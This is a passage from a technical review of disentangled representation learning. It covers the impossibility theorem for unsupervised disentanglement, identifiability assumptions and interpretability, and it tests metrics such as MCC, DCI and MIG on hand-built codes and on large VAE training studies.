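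c = (a + b)/√2 and e = (b − a)/√2

The original pair has probability density (1/2π) · exp(−(a² + b²)/2). Since c² + e² = a² + b², and a rotation doesn't stretch space, the density of the new pair is (1/2π) · exp(−(c² + e²)/2). So c and e are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

Suppose a second program picks c and e at random, calculates a = (c − e)/√2 and b = (c + e)/√2, and draws the heart. The two programs are equally likely to produce any given image, so nobody can tell which one is running from the images alone, however many they see.

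The scores do depend on which program is running. An encoder that puts size in one dimension and position in another gets an MCC and a DCI disentanglement of 1 when scored against the first program's records. Scored against the second program's records, it gets 0.71 and 0, the same as the entangled code x + y and x − y. Nothing in the distribution of the images supports calling the second program contrived, though it may seem so to people because raising c makes the heart bigger and also moves it to the right.

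Independent standard bell curves are a special case because rotating them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, whereas a rotated square of evenly spread values no longer looks the same. The proof therefore converts each factor to a bell curve first, by replacing each value with its percentile and then with the matching point on a standard bell curve. It mixes the results with a rotation or reflection matrix that has no zero entries, then reverses the conversions. For two factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, a 45-degree rotation sends the pair (0.5, 0.9) to about (0.82, 0.82) and leaves (0.5, 0.5) unchanged, so changing only the second original factor changes both of the new ones.

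The theorem applies only to independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. Hyvärinen and Pajunen had already shown in 1999 that nonlinear independent component analysis has no unique solution in general. The newer theorem adds an explicit way to construct alternative solutions that are completely entangled with the original factors.

### What the theorem implies for metrics

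Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, stress that the impossibility result holds even with infinitely many images. It also applies to evaluation, because a score computed only from images and codes has to be the same whichever program made the images, so it can't show that a code has found the true factors. This limits label-free metrics such as Do and Tran's WSEPIN. To show that a code has found the true factors, an evaluator also needs labels or an assumption about how the images depend on the factors.

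The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible way of generating data. Learning may still succeed in practice, because real data may have structure that a method can exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires a model that favours some solutions over others and data for which the favoured solutions are the right ones. How often this happens with VAEs is an empirical question.

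### Conditions that make the factors unique

Researchers who study identifiability look for assumptions that rule out the alternatives. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019), for example, assumes that each image comes with an extra observed variable, such as a class label, a time index or the previous frames of a video, and that the factors are independent once this variable is known.

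To see why this helps, suppose the hearts come from two recording sessions. Position has variance 1 in both sessions, while size has variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The rotated numbers c and e are independent in the first session but have a correlation of −0.6 in the second. A learner that is given each image's session and looks for factors that are independent in both sessions can therefore reject c and e. If only the averages had changed between sessions, c and e would have been independent in both, and the ambiguity would have remained.

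Eliminating one rival in this way proves little, because others may survive. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022) makes the same point about the field in general, arguing that ruling out families of counterexamples is necessary for identifiability but not sufficient. Khemakhem and colleagues do prove a full result, showing that under their conditions a learner recovers the factors up to a separate transformation of each one, followed by a linear mixture. If the factors' distributions vary with the extra variable in more than their averages, the mixture usually reduces to a reordering.

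The extra variable is still a form of supervision, if a weak one. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, do without it by restricting how factors may affect the data. Their main assumption is that factors have orthogonal effects: if a small change in one factor alters the pixels in one direction, a small change in another alters them in a direction at right angles to it. In symbols, with g as the function from factors to images,

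(∂g/∂vᵢ) · (∂g/∂vⱼ) = 0 for all i ≠ j

They prove that, under this condition and a further technical one on how effects combine, independent factors are unique up to reordering and a separate (possibly nonlinear) transformation of each factor, as long as at most one follows a bell curve. If two or more do, as with a and b above, a rotation can preserve both the independence and the right angles. They also prove uniqueness for dependent factors if the factors have a limited range and every combination of values is possible.

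Simon and colleagues say their result challenges the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns arbitrary ways of generating data. Orthogonality is the kind of assumption Locatello and colleagues said was needed.

It may also explain why VAEs often work on synthetic images. A VAE's encoder adds independent noise to each code dimension, and earlier work had shown that this pushes the model towards orthogonal effects. Simon and colleagues tested this by giving a β-VAE a more flexible noise distribution, which removes that pressure but keeps the pressure towards independent dimensions. Average DCI disentanglement over ten runs fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D, and scores on the four other metrics also fell. This is good evidence that independence alone doesn't explain what VAEs learn. But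 even the best of the three standard VAEs tested averaged only 0.30 on dSprites, which doesn't satisfy the theory's assumptions because shape is not continuous and a square looks the same after a quarter turn.

Simon and colleagues go further and treat orthogonal effects as part of what makes something a meaningful concept. Hue and size are a difficulty for this view, because most people would call them separate properties even though their effects on an image can overlap. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) examines images of a coloured object on a black background. Hue and size have orthogonal effects on the red, green and blue (RGB) pixel values if the colour, treated as a vector, keeps the same length as the hue changes. Standard hues differ in length. Pure red is (1, 0, 0), with length 1, and pure yellow is (1, 1, 0), with length √2. Shifting an orange object towards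 yellow and making it larger both add light, so the two effects overlap.

The requirement that all combinations be possible can also favour factors that people would not choose. Simon and colleagues use the example of a ball on a rectangular field. Its position could be described by x and y or by distance and angle, and both pairs have orthogonal effects. Only x and y allow every combination, because the greatest possible distance depends on the angle. But if the ball can only move within the area that a windscreen wiper sweeps, every distance is possible at every angle, while some pairs of x and y fall outside the area. Under the theory, the factors are then distance and angle, even for someone who thinks in terms of left, right, up and down.

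### From matching the factors to being interpretable

A perfect set of scores on dSprites shows that the code dimensions match the settings a program used to draw the shapes. To conclude that people can interpret the code, one needs three more premises:

- The program's settings are properties that people would use to describe the images.
- When a dimension depends on one such property, people can follow how it varies with that property.
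- People who can follow each dimension can understand the code as a whole.

Papers on metrics seldom defend the premise that the generating factors, the settings of the program that produced the data, are interpretable. Sepliarskaia and colleagues, for example, assume it. The assumption matters because the scores replaced human judges, whom Kim and Mnih considered too slow and too subjective.

The formal definitions also leave the choice of factors to the researcher. *Enriching Disentanglement* (Zhang and Sugiyama, 2023) defines modularity in terms of a set of factors, such as colour and shape, and a function that generates data from them. An encoder is modular if running the generator and then the encoder amounts to applying a separate function to each factor. If the researcher describes the same images with different factors, the same encoder can stop being modular.

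Suppose a code represents a heart's rotation by its sine and cosine. If the dataset also records the sine and cosine, the MCC is 1. If the dataset instead records the angle as a number from 0° to 360°, the MCC is only 0.78, the strength of the correlation between an angle and its sine. Similarly, a dimension that stores the angle as one number is modular if the dataset records angles, but it mixes two factors if the dataset records sines and cosines. People can understand either description, so the difference in score has nothing to do with interpretability.

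A dataset can record colour as red, green and blue (RGB) or as hue, saturation and brightness (HSV). Dimming an orange object changes one number in HSV but two in RGB, so a code that matches one is entangled when scored against the other. A code could get a perfect score against RGB records even though few people think of brown as a certain amount of red plus half as much green.

Researchers have used both descriptions. Locatello and colleagues made their coloured version of dSprites by scaling the red, green and blue channels separately. *SCAN* (2017), which trained a β-VAE on scenes from a 3D game environment, first converted the images to HSV because hue is closer to the human idea of colour. The training images therefore reflected the researchers' knowledge of how people think about colour before unsupervised learning began.

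A researcher can choose how to record colour, split one factor into several, or merge several into one. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) argues that such choices are subjective and that the literature mostly ignores them.

**A circuit.** Joshi and colleagues give an example in which even the number of factors is open to choice. Current flows through a resistor while sensors record the surrounding temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. All four are real quantities that an engineer could measure separately, but two laws connect them:

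R = R₀ · (1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = I · R

Here R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α describes how strongly the material responds to heat. The temperature and the current determine the other two factors, so the four factors have only two degrees of freedom.

A code with one dimension for temperature and one for current has a DCI disentanglement score of 1 if the dataset records only those two quantities. If the dataset also records resistance and voltage, the score falls, although the code is just as complete and just as easy to read. This happens because the temperature dimension also predicts resistance, and both dimensions help to predict voltage. If the predictor for voltage relies on the two dimensions equally, the score is about 0.35. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on what the code is for, and that nobody can determine it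 from the code alone.

These examples suggest that a high score is neither necessary nor sufficient for interpretability, but the two still go together in some cases. Hardly anyone would dispute that size and position are sensible ways to describe a heart in dSprites. It is reasonable to treat the score as a sign of interpretability when the dataset's makers chose factors that people already have words for, but doing so for any other dataset needs a separate argument.

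### Alignment with a person's concepts

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, propose replacing the generating factors with the concepts of a particular person, which can differ greatly from those factors. A colour-blind person cannot distinguish some of the wavelengths that produced an image. Most people know nothing about the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, but they understand the concept of redness. Concepts also vary between people. "Intraepithelial", for example, may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but useless in one for a patient.

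Marconato and colleagues define interpretability through a game of transferring names. A person has a set of knobs, one for each of their concepts, and a display of the code dimensions. They turn the knob for size and watch the display. If they can tell which dimension responds and how, they can call that dimension "size". A code is aligned with the person's concepts if two conditions hold for every dimension that is supposed to be interpretable:

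1. The dimension depends on one concept and stays the same when the others change.
2. As the value of the concept increases, the average value of the dimension always rises or always falls.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement in the sense of modularity. Alignment is therefore stricter than disentanglement with respect to the same concepts, and the second condition is what it adds. (It does not require compactness. A code that stores a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit can still be aligned, since both dimensions have an obvious name.)

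A dimension can meet the first condition and still be unreadable. Suppose it encodes the six sizes in dSprites, from smallest to largest, as 4, 1, 6, 3, 5 and 2. It depends only on size and identifies the size exactly, so metrics based on mutual information do not penalize it. But a person who made the heart slightly bigger could not guess whether the dimension's value would go up or down. The Spearman correlation between size and that value, which takes order into account, is only −0.03. This is a counterexample to the premise that people can follow any dimension that depends on a single property.

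The second condition is too strict for some sensible codes, because neither the sine nor the cosine of an angle rises all the way round the circle, and categories such as shape have no natural order. Marconato and colleagues therefore define a looser version for blocks of related concepts. Dimensions within a block may mix its concepts, as when a code gives an object's position in polar coordinates, as long as the person can anticipate the result. Rotating and shifting the axes is acceptable. A conformal map of the position, which preserves angles but can bend the axes into curves, might not be, even though it loses no information and keeps effects at right angles. Marconato and colleagues consider it a psychological question which mixtures people can anticipate, and suggest answering it with user studies.

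In practice, the proposal changes the labels more than the formulas. For the simple case without blocks, Marconato and colleagues consider DCI with a linear predictor. A perfect score implies both conditions, but the score is too low when the relationship between a dimension and a concept is curved. They prefer to test the conditions separately, using a score such as IRS for the first and a rank correlation for the second. They also list MIG for the first, but MIG measures compactness instead. None of the existing metrics suits the block version or concepts that influence one another.

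All of these tests need labels from the person in question. Crowd workers cannot supply a radiologist's concepts, and general collections of labels may leave out concepts that matter to the radiologist or use a familiar word in a different sense. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on general labels, then adjusting the model with a few labels from the individual. They leave open how to estimate alignment without a full set of labels.

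Alignment does not guarantee understanding. A person who is distracted, confused or facing too much information at once may misread an explanation even if it is built from aligned concepts. Perfect alignment isn't always necessary either. People often communicate well with words that they understand slightly differently, and someone who wants to know why a model called an apple ripe needs the model's concept of red to match their own, but not its concept of blue.

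## Tests on representations built by hand

A disentanglement score can mislead even when the factors are well chosen, because the metric may not correctly measure how well the code matches them. Such errors are hard to detect in trained models, because nobody knows the true relationship between factors and code well enough. If a model scores 0.4, it may have mixed up the factors, or the metric may have scored a good code too low. In a review that first appeared in 2020 and was revised in 2022, Carbonneau and colleagues therefore tested the metrics without images or models, apart from one comparison of trained β-VAEs. They drew random values for the factors, calculated the code from those values with their own formula, and applied the metrics to both.

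If a hand-written formula copies a heart's size into one dimension of the code and its x-position into another, the code is modular, compact and explicit. A metric is wrong if it scores this code below 1, or a code of random numbers above 0.

This design can't show how often such errors occur in practice, because a formula can produce codes that no trained model would learn. It also involves no people, so a metric could pass every test and still be unrelated to what people can interpret. The correct score also depends on how the property is defined, and some published counterexamples show errors under one definition of modularity but correct scores under another.

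### What a metric should do

Sepliarskaia and colleagues make two demands of a metric that targets some property, such as modularity. It should give a high score to every code that has the property and a low score to every code that lacks it. Joshi and colleagues, who released their paper in February 2026 and published it at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence that August, ask for four more specific things:

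- **Correlated factors.** The score depends on the encoder and not on how strongly the factors happen to correlate in the data.
- **Missing factors.** A code that captures everything that varies independently scores 1, even if it leaves out a redundant factor. A code that loses an independent factor scores less than 1.
- **Extra dimensions.** Adding code dimensions leaves the score unchanged if the code recovers the factors in the same way as before.
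- **Noise.** A code that has nothing to do with the factors scores about 0, however many dimensions and samples there are.

They mainly tested MCC, linear R² and DCI disentanglement. MCC matters most, since 25 of the 62 papers they reviewed relied on it. Most of their tests used five factors and 1,000 samples. None of the metrics met all four requirements.

### Noise

Carbonneau and colleagues started from a perfect code for eight independent factors and gradually replaced it with noise:

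z = (1 − α) · v + α · n

Here v holds the factor values, n holds random numbers between 0 and 1, and α rises from 0 to 1. The experiment used 20,000 samples and averaged the scores over 100 repetitions.

At α = 0, most metrics correctly gave the code a perfect score. IRS fell short because images in the same bin still differ slightly in the factor that is supposed to be fixed. Explicitness fell short because it trains 80 classifiers here, one for each of ten bins of each factor, and some stop before reaching the best solution.

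At α = 1, the code is pure noise, yet its modularity and compactness scores under DCI with the lasso were both above 0.3. The lasso sets most weights to zero, and the few left by chance look like clean links between one dimension and one factor. Ridgeway and Mozer's Modularity score was also much too high, because it depends only on ratios. A dimension with only 0.002 bits of information about one factor and 0.001 about each of the others still scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. An evaluator who also checks explicitness will catch both errors.

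Between the two extremes, each dimension still follows one factor but less accurately, so explicitness should fall while modularity and compactness stay high. DCI and the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores were fairly robust to this noise, although some of DCI's robustness comes from the same chance links. The information-based metrics were not robust, because noise pushes values into neighbouring bins and lowers the measured mutual information. A low MIG can therefore result from noise rather than entanglement.

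**The noise floor of MCC.** MCC scores noise too high because it searches for the best pairing of dimensions and factors. Joshi and colleagues derive the size of this effect for a code with m dimensions, all unrelated to the factors, evaluated on n samples.

1. Every true correlation is 0. In the sample, each one varies around 0 with a standard deviation of about 1/√n.
2. For a given factor, MCC can pick the largest of m such correlations. The probability that a bell-curve variable lies more than t standard deviations from its mean shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2), so about m · exp(−t²/2) of the m correlations lie that far out. This number reaches 1 at t = √(2 log m), with the natural logarithm, which is roughly where the largest one lies.
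3. Multiplying by the standard deviation gives √(2 log m / n).
4. MCC must pair each factor with a different dimension. If there are many more dimensions than factors, every factor still has nearly m candidates, and averaging over the factors leaves the value about the same.

With 100 dimensions, this gives a code that contains no information about the factors an MCC of about 0.30 on 100 samples and 0.03 on 10,000.

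The scores in Joshi and colleagues' experiment were higher than that. Pure noise got an MCC of 0.83 when the code had as many dimensions as there were factors and half as many as there were samples. For this case they list a value of 0.48 from the formula, which corresponds to ten dimensions and 20 samples. They attribute the difference to the small numbers, but that can't fully explain it. The expected square of a chance correlation is 1/(n − 1), so the squares of the 100 correlations between ten dimensions and ten factors add up to 100/19 on average. Even if the ten chosen pairs accounted for this whole sum, the expected MCC could not exceed √(10/19), or 0.73. Perhaps they computed MCC on only four samples, by holding out a fifth of the data as they did for the metrics that train a predictor.

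MCC is biased on small samples, whatever the reason for that number. Joshi and colleagues therefore advise against trusting it when the number of dimensions exceeds a tenth of the number of samples. This rule of thumb is less convincing, because the number of dimensions appears only inside a logarithm in their formula, so the number of samples matters far more. With 10 dimensions and 20 samples, the floor is 0.48. With 4,096 dimensions and 500 samples, it is 0.18, even though the ratio of dimensions to samples is 16 times as high.

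They also advise computing every metric on a random code of the same size and reporting the result next to the real score. This works whether or not the formula is accurate. It also helps to choose the pairs on one set of samples and measure their correlations on another, as *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) does, because a chance correlation is unlikely to recur in new data. R² stayed near 0 on noise throughout Joshi and colleagues' tests because they measured its predictions on held-out samples. DCI disentanglement rose moderately when samples were scarce.

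### Mixing

In their next experiment, Carbonneau and colleagues blended neighbouring factors:

zⱼ = (1 − α) · vⱼ + α · vⱼ₋₁

The first dimension blends in the last factor, so the eight factors form a ring. At α = 0.5, every dimension is an equal mixture of two factors, and every factor affects two dimensions. The factor values can still be fully recovered for most values of α, so the experiment is meant to lower only modularity and compactness.

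The BetaVAE score stayed perfect even when the factors were mixed equally. In that case, its classifier receives an average difference of about 0.23 in a dimension where both factors vary and 0.17 where one of them is fixed. Fixing a factor therefore lowers the average in exactly two neighbouring dimensions. Each factor has its own pair, so the classifier can identify which one was fixed even though no dimension follows a single factor.

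Sepliarskaia and colleagues found similar failures with three factors. In one of their codes, each dimension copies one of two factors, chosen at random for each sample, and the BetaVAE score is 0.997. The FactorVAE score is 1 for another code in which every dimension mixes all three factors in similar amounts:

- z₁ = 0.5v₁ + 0.4v₂ + 0.5v₃
- z₂ = 0.4v₁ + 0.5v₂ + 0.5v₃
- z₃ = 0.4v₁ + 0.4v₂ + 0.6v₃

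Fixing v₁ removes about 38% of the variance of z₁ and 24% of the variance of z₂ and z₃, so z₁ has the lowest variance whenever v₁ is fixed. Likewise, z₂ has the lowest variance when v₂ is fixed, and z₃ when v₃ is fixed. The FactorVAE score depends only on which dimension has the lowest variance, not on how much lower it is.

The BetaVAE score shows the same weakness in a less contrived case, a rotation of three factors. Zhang and Sugiyama tested a randomly rotated code using a grid of 11 values per factor. The code got a BetaVAE score of 0.96, but only 0.40 for DCI disentanglement and 0.17 for MIG. These results are strong evidence against using the BetaVAE score to measure modularity, because an encoder produces this kind of mixture when it recovers the right information along the wrong axes.

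Metrics based on gaps have the opposite problem. When each dimension mixes two factors equally, the two most informative dimensions for each factor tie, so MIG is 0. MIG is also 0 when every dimension mixes all eight factors equally, which is far worse. DCI disentanglement distinguishes these cases, giving 1 − log 2/log 8, or 0.67, to a dimension that depends equally on two of the eight factors and 0 to one that depends equally on all eight.

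DCI can also seem too harsh. Sepliarskaia and colleagues describe a code with 11 factors in which each dimension has 80% of its importance for one factor and 2% for each of the other ten. Its DCI disentanglement score is only 0.6, which they consider a failure of the metric because every dimension clearly has a main factor. That judgment is debatable, since a fifth of each dimension's importance goes to factors it should ignore, and any metric has to weigh many small amounts of misplaced importance against one large amount.

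### Copies and extra dimensions

If a code stores each factor twice, it is less compact but just as modular. Carbonneau and colleagues built three such codes, each with eight dimensions:

| Code | MIG | SAP | DCI completeness, lasso | DCI completeness, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four angles, each stored as a sine and a cosine | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Four factors, two copies each | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
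| Two factors, four copies each | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

All four columns are meant to reflect compactness, which is lowest in the bottom row, but only the random forest version of DCI scores that row lowest. MIG gives 0 to both two copies and four, because the best two dimensions tie in each. SAP gives the angles 0.6 only because it uses linear regression. Over a full turn, a linear fit on the sine explains about 61% of an angle's variance and a linear fit on the cosine explains none, so the two dimensions do not tie.

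More surprisingly, Zhang and Sugiyama report perfect DCI disentanglement and BetaVAE scores for several codes that copy the factors but that they class as not modular. One of them stores factors 2 and 3 in its first block of dimensions, 1 and 3 in its second, and 1 and 2 in its third. Another stores the three factors in a different order. These codes count as not modular only because Zhang and Sugiyama decide in advance which block belongs to which factor. Each dimension copies a single factor, so a perfect score is correct under Ridgeway and Mozer's definition of modularity. Zhang and Sugiyama's stricter definition suits someone who needs to find colour in the same place in every model.

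Some of the other scores in Zhang and Sugiyama's table are hard to reconcile with the standard formulas. They report a MIG of 1 for codes that store a factor more than once, although the copies should tie and give a gap of 0, as Carbonneau and colleagues found. They also report a FactorVAE score of 0 for the reordered code, although Kim and Mnih's majority rule would be fitted to the new order and give 1. They must have computed both scores differently.

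They propose their own metric, which holds one factor fixed, varies the others, and measures how much the block assigned to the fixed factor moves. They prove that this movement is zero exactly when the code is modular in their sense, and they convert it to a score between 0 and 1. The proof covers only perfect codes. With variance as the measure of movement, the rotated code scores 0.80 and random noise scores 0.78, so a score of 0.8 means little. With the largest movement instead, both score 0.05.

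Extra dimensions cause different errors in MCC and DCI. Joshi and colleagues spread each of five factors over several dimensions. They first used a sine and a cosine for each factor, then divided the factor's range into more and more intervals, with one dimension per interval. No single dimension could represent a whole factor, so MCC fell from about 0.85 with two dimensions per factor to 0.65 with ten, even though the code lost no useful information. DCI disentanglement stayed close to 1, which is correct for a modular code.

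The error was in the other direction for a code whose dimensions were all different linear mixtures of the five factors. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 dimensions per factor to 0.80 with ten, although every dimension was still a mixture. This is probably because some mixtures happen to be close to a single factor. Among 50 random directions in a five-dimensional space, the best one for a given factor typically has a correlation of nearly 0.9 with it, compared with about 0.7 for the best of seven or eight. A predictor will rely on these dimensions, and DCI gives little weight to those that no predictor uses. The score therefore describes the best few dimensions more than the whole code, where someone inspecting the dimensions one by one would find mostly mixtures.

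### Curved relationships

A dimension that rises steadily with one factor is modular and compact even if the relationship is curved. Carbonneau and colleagues tested this by replacing a straight-line relationship with a tangent curve, which is nearly flat in the middle and very steep at both ends. DCI with the lasso still gave accurate scores for modularity and compactness, but its explicitness score and SAP fell because both rely on a linear fit. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give a simpler example, in which each dimension is the 15th power of a factor between −1 and 1. The code is perfectly compact, but its SAP score is 0.32.

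SAP can also be too high for the same reason. In a second example from Sepliarskaia and colleagues, two dimensions copy the two factors, and a third contains the sum of their 25th powers. The third dimension depends on both factors, but a straight line hardly detects this, and they report a SAP of 0.98. (Its regression formula gives about 0.90, which is still high.)

Sepliarskaia and colleagues conclude that MIG is the only one of the five older metrics they examined that meets both of their requirements, because mutual information does not depend on the shape of a relationship. That is true of exact mutual information, but not of the usual estimate, which uses bins of equal width. With the most extreme curve that Carbonneau and colleagues used, about 97% of the samples fall into the middle two of ten bins. The binned dimension has an entropy of about 1.2 bits, while the factor has 3.3, so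 MIG can't exceed 0.37 for a code that should score 1. Most metrics that use bins failed this test. Bins that each hold the same number of samples would remove this particular error, because a curve that always rises keeps the samples in the same order.

Joshi and colleagues likewise found that information-based metrics did badly on curved codes, while DCI disentanglement and the Spearman version of MCC were stable.

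### Missing factors

Carbonneau and colleagues took a perfect code for eight factors and gave the metrics labels for fewer and fewer of them. The code did not change, so its scores shouldn't have changed either. Most scores stayed stable, but IRS, MIG-sup, the Modularity score and Z-max Variance fell. MIG-sup and the Modularity score count every dimension equally, including those that follow unlabelled factors and contain no information about the labelled ones. IRS and Z-max Variance rely on the assumption that fixing all the labelled factors fixes the code. Carbonneau and colleagues advise against using these four metrics on real data, where some factors are almost always unlabelled.

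DCI passed because it weights each dimension by its total importance, but this weighting can hide a factor that the code has nearly lost. Sepliarskaia and colleagues describe a code with two factors and two dimensions. The first dimension has an importance of 1 for the first factor and 0 for the second, while the second dimension has 0.01 for the first factor and 0.09 for the second. DCI disentanglement is 0.957, even though the code captures very little of the second factor. The informativeness score should reveal the loss, which is a good reason to report the three DCI scores together.

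The BetaVAE score treats missing factors oddly. If a modular code captures c of K factors, the classifier can recognise those c and must guess among the rest, so its expected accuracy is (c + 1)/K. A code that captures two factors out of ten gets 0.3 even though it is perfectly modular, which Sepliarskaia and colleagues object to. A code that captures nine gets 1, which is the flaw that Kim and Mnih pointed out. The classifier can identify the tenth factor because it is the only one left when none of the other nine is fixed.

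Joshi and colleagues tested codes that copy some of ten independent factors and omit the others, but the February version of their paper is inconsistent about which metric misses the omissions. According to the caption of the opening figure, DCI disentanglement stays perfect even when nine of the ten factors are gone, and a proof in the appendix supports this. According to the main text, DCI disentanglement declines steadily, while MCC stays at 1 even when only one factor is left.

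Both accounts can be correct, because the result depends on details of the computation. Suppose a one-dimensional code copies one of ten factors and omits the other nine. A lasso trained to predict an omitted factor should have weights near zero, so the dimension appears to matter for only the copied factor, and DCI disentanglement is 1. But software for tree-based predictors often rescales the importances to sum to 1 for every factor, even when the predictor has learned nothing useful. The dimension then appears equally important for all ten factors, and the score is 0. MCC is 1 if the evaluator averages over the single matched pair, and 0.1 if the evaluator divides by the number of factors. A paper that reports either metric on a code with fewer dimensions than factors needs to state which version it used.

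R² behaves more predictably. It falls in proportion to the share of factors that remain, because the predictor has to recover all ten.

A code loses no information by leaving out a factor that the others determine. When one factor was the cube of another and the code dropped it, R² and DCI disentanglement stayed close to 1, because a flexible predictor could recover the missing factor from the one that remained. Both scores fell when the dropped factor depended jointly on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance. MCC stayed at 1 in both cases, but it also stayed at 1 when the code dropped independent factors.

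### Correlated factors

All of Carbonneau and colleagues' hand-built tests use independent factors. Joshi and colleagues kept the code's formula fixed and changed only the correlation ρ between the factors. Consider two factors with equal variance and a code that leaks a fraction ε of each factor into the other's dimension:

z₁ = v₁ + εv₂ and z₂ = εv₁ + v₂

The correlation between each dimension and its main factor, and therefore the MCC, is

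(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With ε = 0.5, this correlation is 0.89 for independent factors, 0.95 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.99 at ρ = 0.9. As ρ approaches 1, the two factors become nearly the same variable, so any blend of them correlates almost perfectly with both. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments with random mixtures, the MCC of an entangled code reached 0.97.

They state as a general result that MCC approaches 1 for entangled codes at both extremes of correlation, but they derive one exception themselves, and the code made of x + y and x − y is another. As the correlation ρ between x and y rises, x − y becomes less correlated with each of them, and MCC falls from 0.71 at ρ = 0 to 0.60 at ρ = 0.9, approaching 0.5 as ρ approaches 1. So correlated factors make MCC unreliable, usually by inflating it.

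DCI disentanglement was close to 0 for almost all the ten-factor mixtures they tried. They call this a false negative, because a linear transformation could recover every factor from the code. But DCI disentanglement is supposed to measure whether each dimension follows one factor, and no dimension in these codes did. Their stronger objection is that a score near 0 doesn't distinguish a thoroughly mixed code from one that contains no information.

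Joshi and colleagues measure how entangled a representation is by the condition number of the mixing matrix, which is the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. This is a poor choice, because a 45-degree rotation mixes two factors completely yet has a condition number of 1, the lowest possible. Their finding that the scores barely follow the condition number is therefore weak evidence against the metrics.

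For correlated factors, they recommend R², which correlation does not affect as long as the code contains all the factors. However, R² does not measure disentanglement, because an invertible mixture of the factors always gets 1. It can also stay high when the code omits a factor. If two factors have a correlation of 0.9 and the code records only the first, a linear regression still explains 81% of the variance of the second, so the average R² is about 0.9.

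Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, propose T-MEX (test-based measurement exclusivity), a score that accounts for correlation between factors. For every pair of a dimension and a factor, it tests whether the dimension still depends on the factor once all the other factors are known. If v₁ and v₂ are related, a dimension that copies v₁ also correlates with v₂, but that dependence vanishes once v₁ is known. A dimension that encodes the mixture v₁ + εv₂ still depends on v₂ after v₁ is known. The score counts the pairs whose test result differs from the expected pattern, so 0 is best. Each test gives only a yes or a no, so T-MEX does not measure how strong a dependence is, and it can miss weak ones when there are few samples. Joshi and colleagues found that it needed about 500 samples to be trustworthy.

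### Choosing a metric

Carbonneau and colleagues prefer DCI with random forests to every other metric they tested. It measures the three properties separately, needs no bins, handles nonlinear relationships and unlabelled factors, and gives low scores to noise. The only drawback they list in their summary is the number of settings to tune. They advise great caution with the intervention-based metrics. They also recommend reporting scores for each factor, because an average can't show whether a model does moderately well on all of them or fails completely on a few.

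The later tests qualify this preference but don't identify a better all-purpose metric. DCI disentanglement scores linear mixtures too high when they have many more dimensions than factors, and its treatment of dropped factors depends on how the software scales importance. Joshi and colleagues consider MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement each reliable for what it measures when the factors are independent and there are as many dimensions as factors. At two dimensions per factor, which is typical of a ten-dimensional VAE trained on dSprites, MCC and DCI disentanglement still separated entangled codes from disentangled ones. Joshi and colleagues did not test categorical factors, such as shape in dSprites, or encoders that add noise to their output, as a VAE's does.

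## Large training studies: do the scores separate methods and predict usefulness?

Tests on hand-built codes can show that a metric scores some representations wrongly, but not how it ranks the models that people train. Researchers have used the metrics mostly to argue that a new method disentangles better than older ones. Between 2018 and 2023, several groups trained large numbers of models to test whether a method's scores reflect the method or luck, whether the metrics agree, and whether models with higher scores are more useful.

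### The study by Locatello and colleagues

Locatello and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They compared six methods: the β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, both versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, which starts training with a tight cap on the information in the code and gradually loosens it. Each method has a setting that controls how strongly it pushes towards disentanglement (β, for the β-VAE), and they tried six values of it. They trained every combination on eight datasets (dSprites and its three harder versions, Shapes3D, Cars3D, SmallNORB and MPI3D), using 50 random seeds, which determine the network's initial weights and other random choices in training. This produced 6 × 6 × 50 × 8 = 14,400 models, and repeating the work would take one graphics processor almost three years.

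Every model used the same network design with ten code dimensions and was trained for 300,000 steps. Locatello and colleagues scored each on seven metrics: the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, IRS, DCI disentanglement, MIG, Modularity and SAP.

The six methods' scores overlapped heavily. No method was consistently best, and no rule for choosing the regularization strength worked across datasets. A lucky run with a badly chosen strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

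To measure this, they calculated how much of the variance in scores one could predict from the method alone. The average was 37%. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% came from the seed. These averages date from the first version of the study, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, which included neither MPI3D nor IRS. The full table in the later version averages 43% and 64%, mostly because IRS depends on the method far more than the other metrics do. Averaged over the eight datasets, the shares are:

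| Metric | Explained by method | Explained by method and strength |
|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE score | 41% | 62% |
| FactorVAE score | 43% | 60% |
| IRS | 71% | 90% |
| DCI disentanglement | 43% | 74% |
| MIG | 35% | 63% |
| Modularity | 41% | 54% |
| SAP | 28% | 47% |

In Locatello and colleagues' original figures, the method accounts for 37% of the variance in scores, the regularization strength for another 22% and the seed for 41%. Strength and seed together therefore matter more than the method, as they conclude, but the method matters about as much as the seed alone. A 37% share is not a small effect. If there were only two methods, with bell-shaped scores of equal spread, their averages would be about 1.5 standard deviations apart, and a random run of the better method would beat a random run of the worse one 86% of the time. With six methods, some pairs may be this far apart while others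 score about the same.

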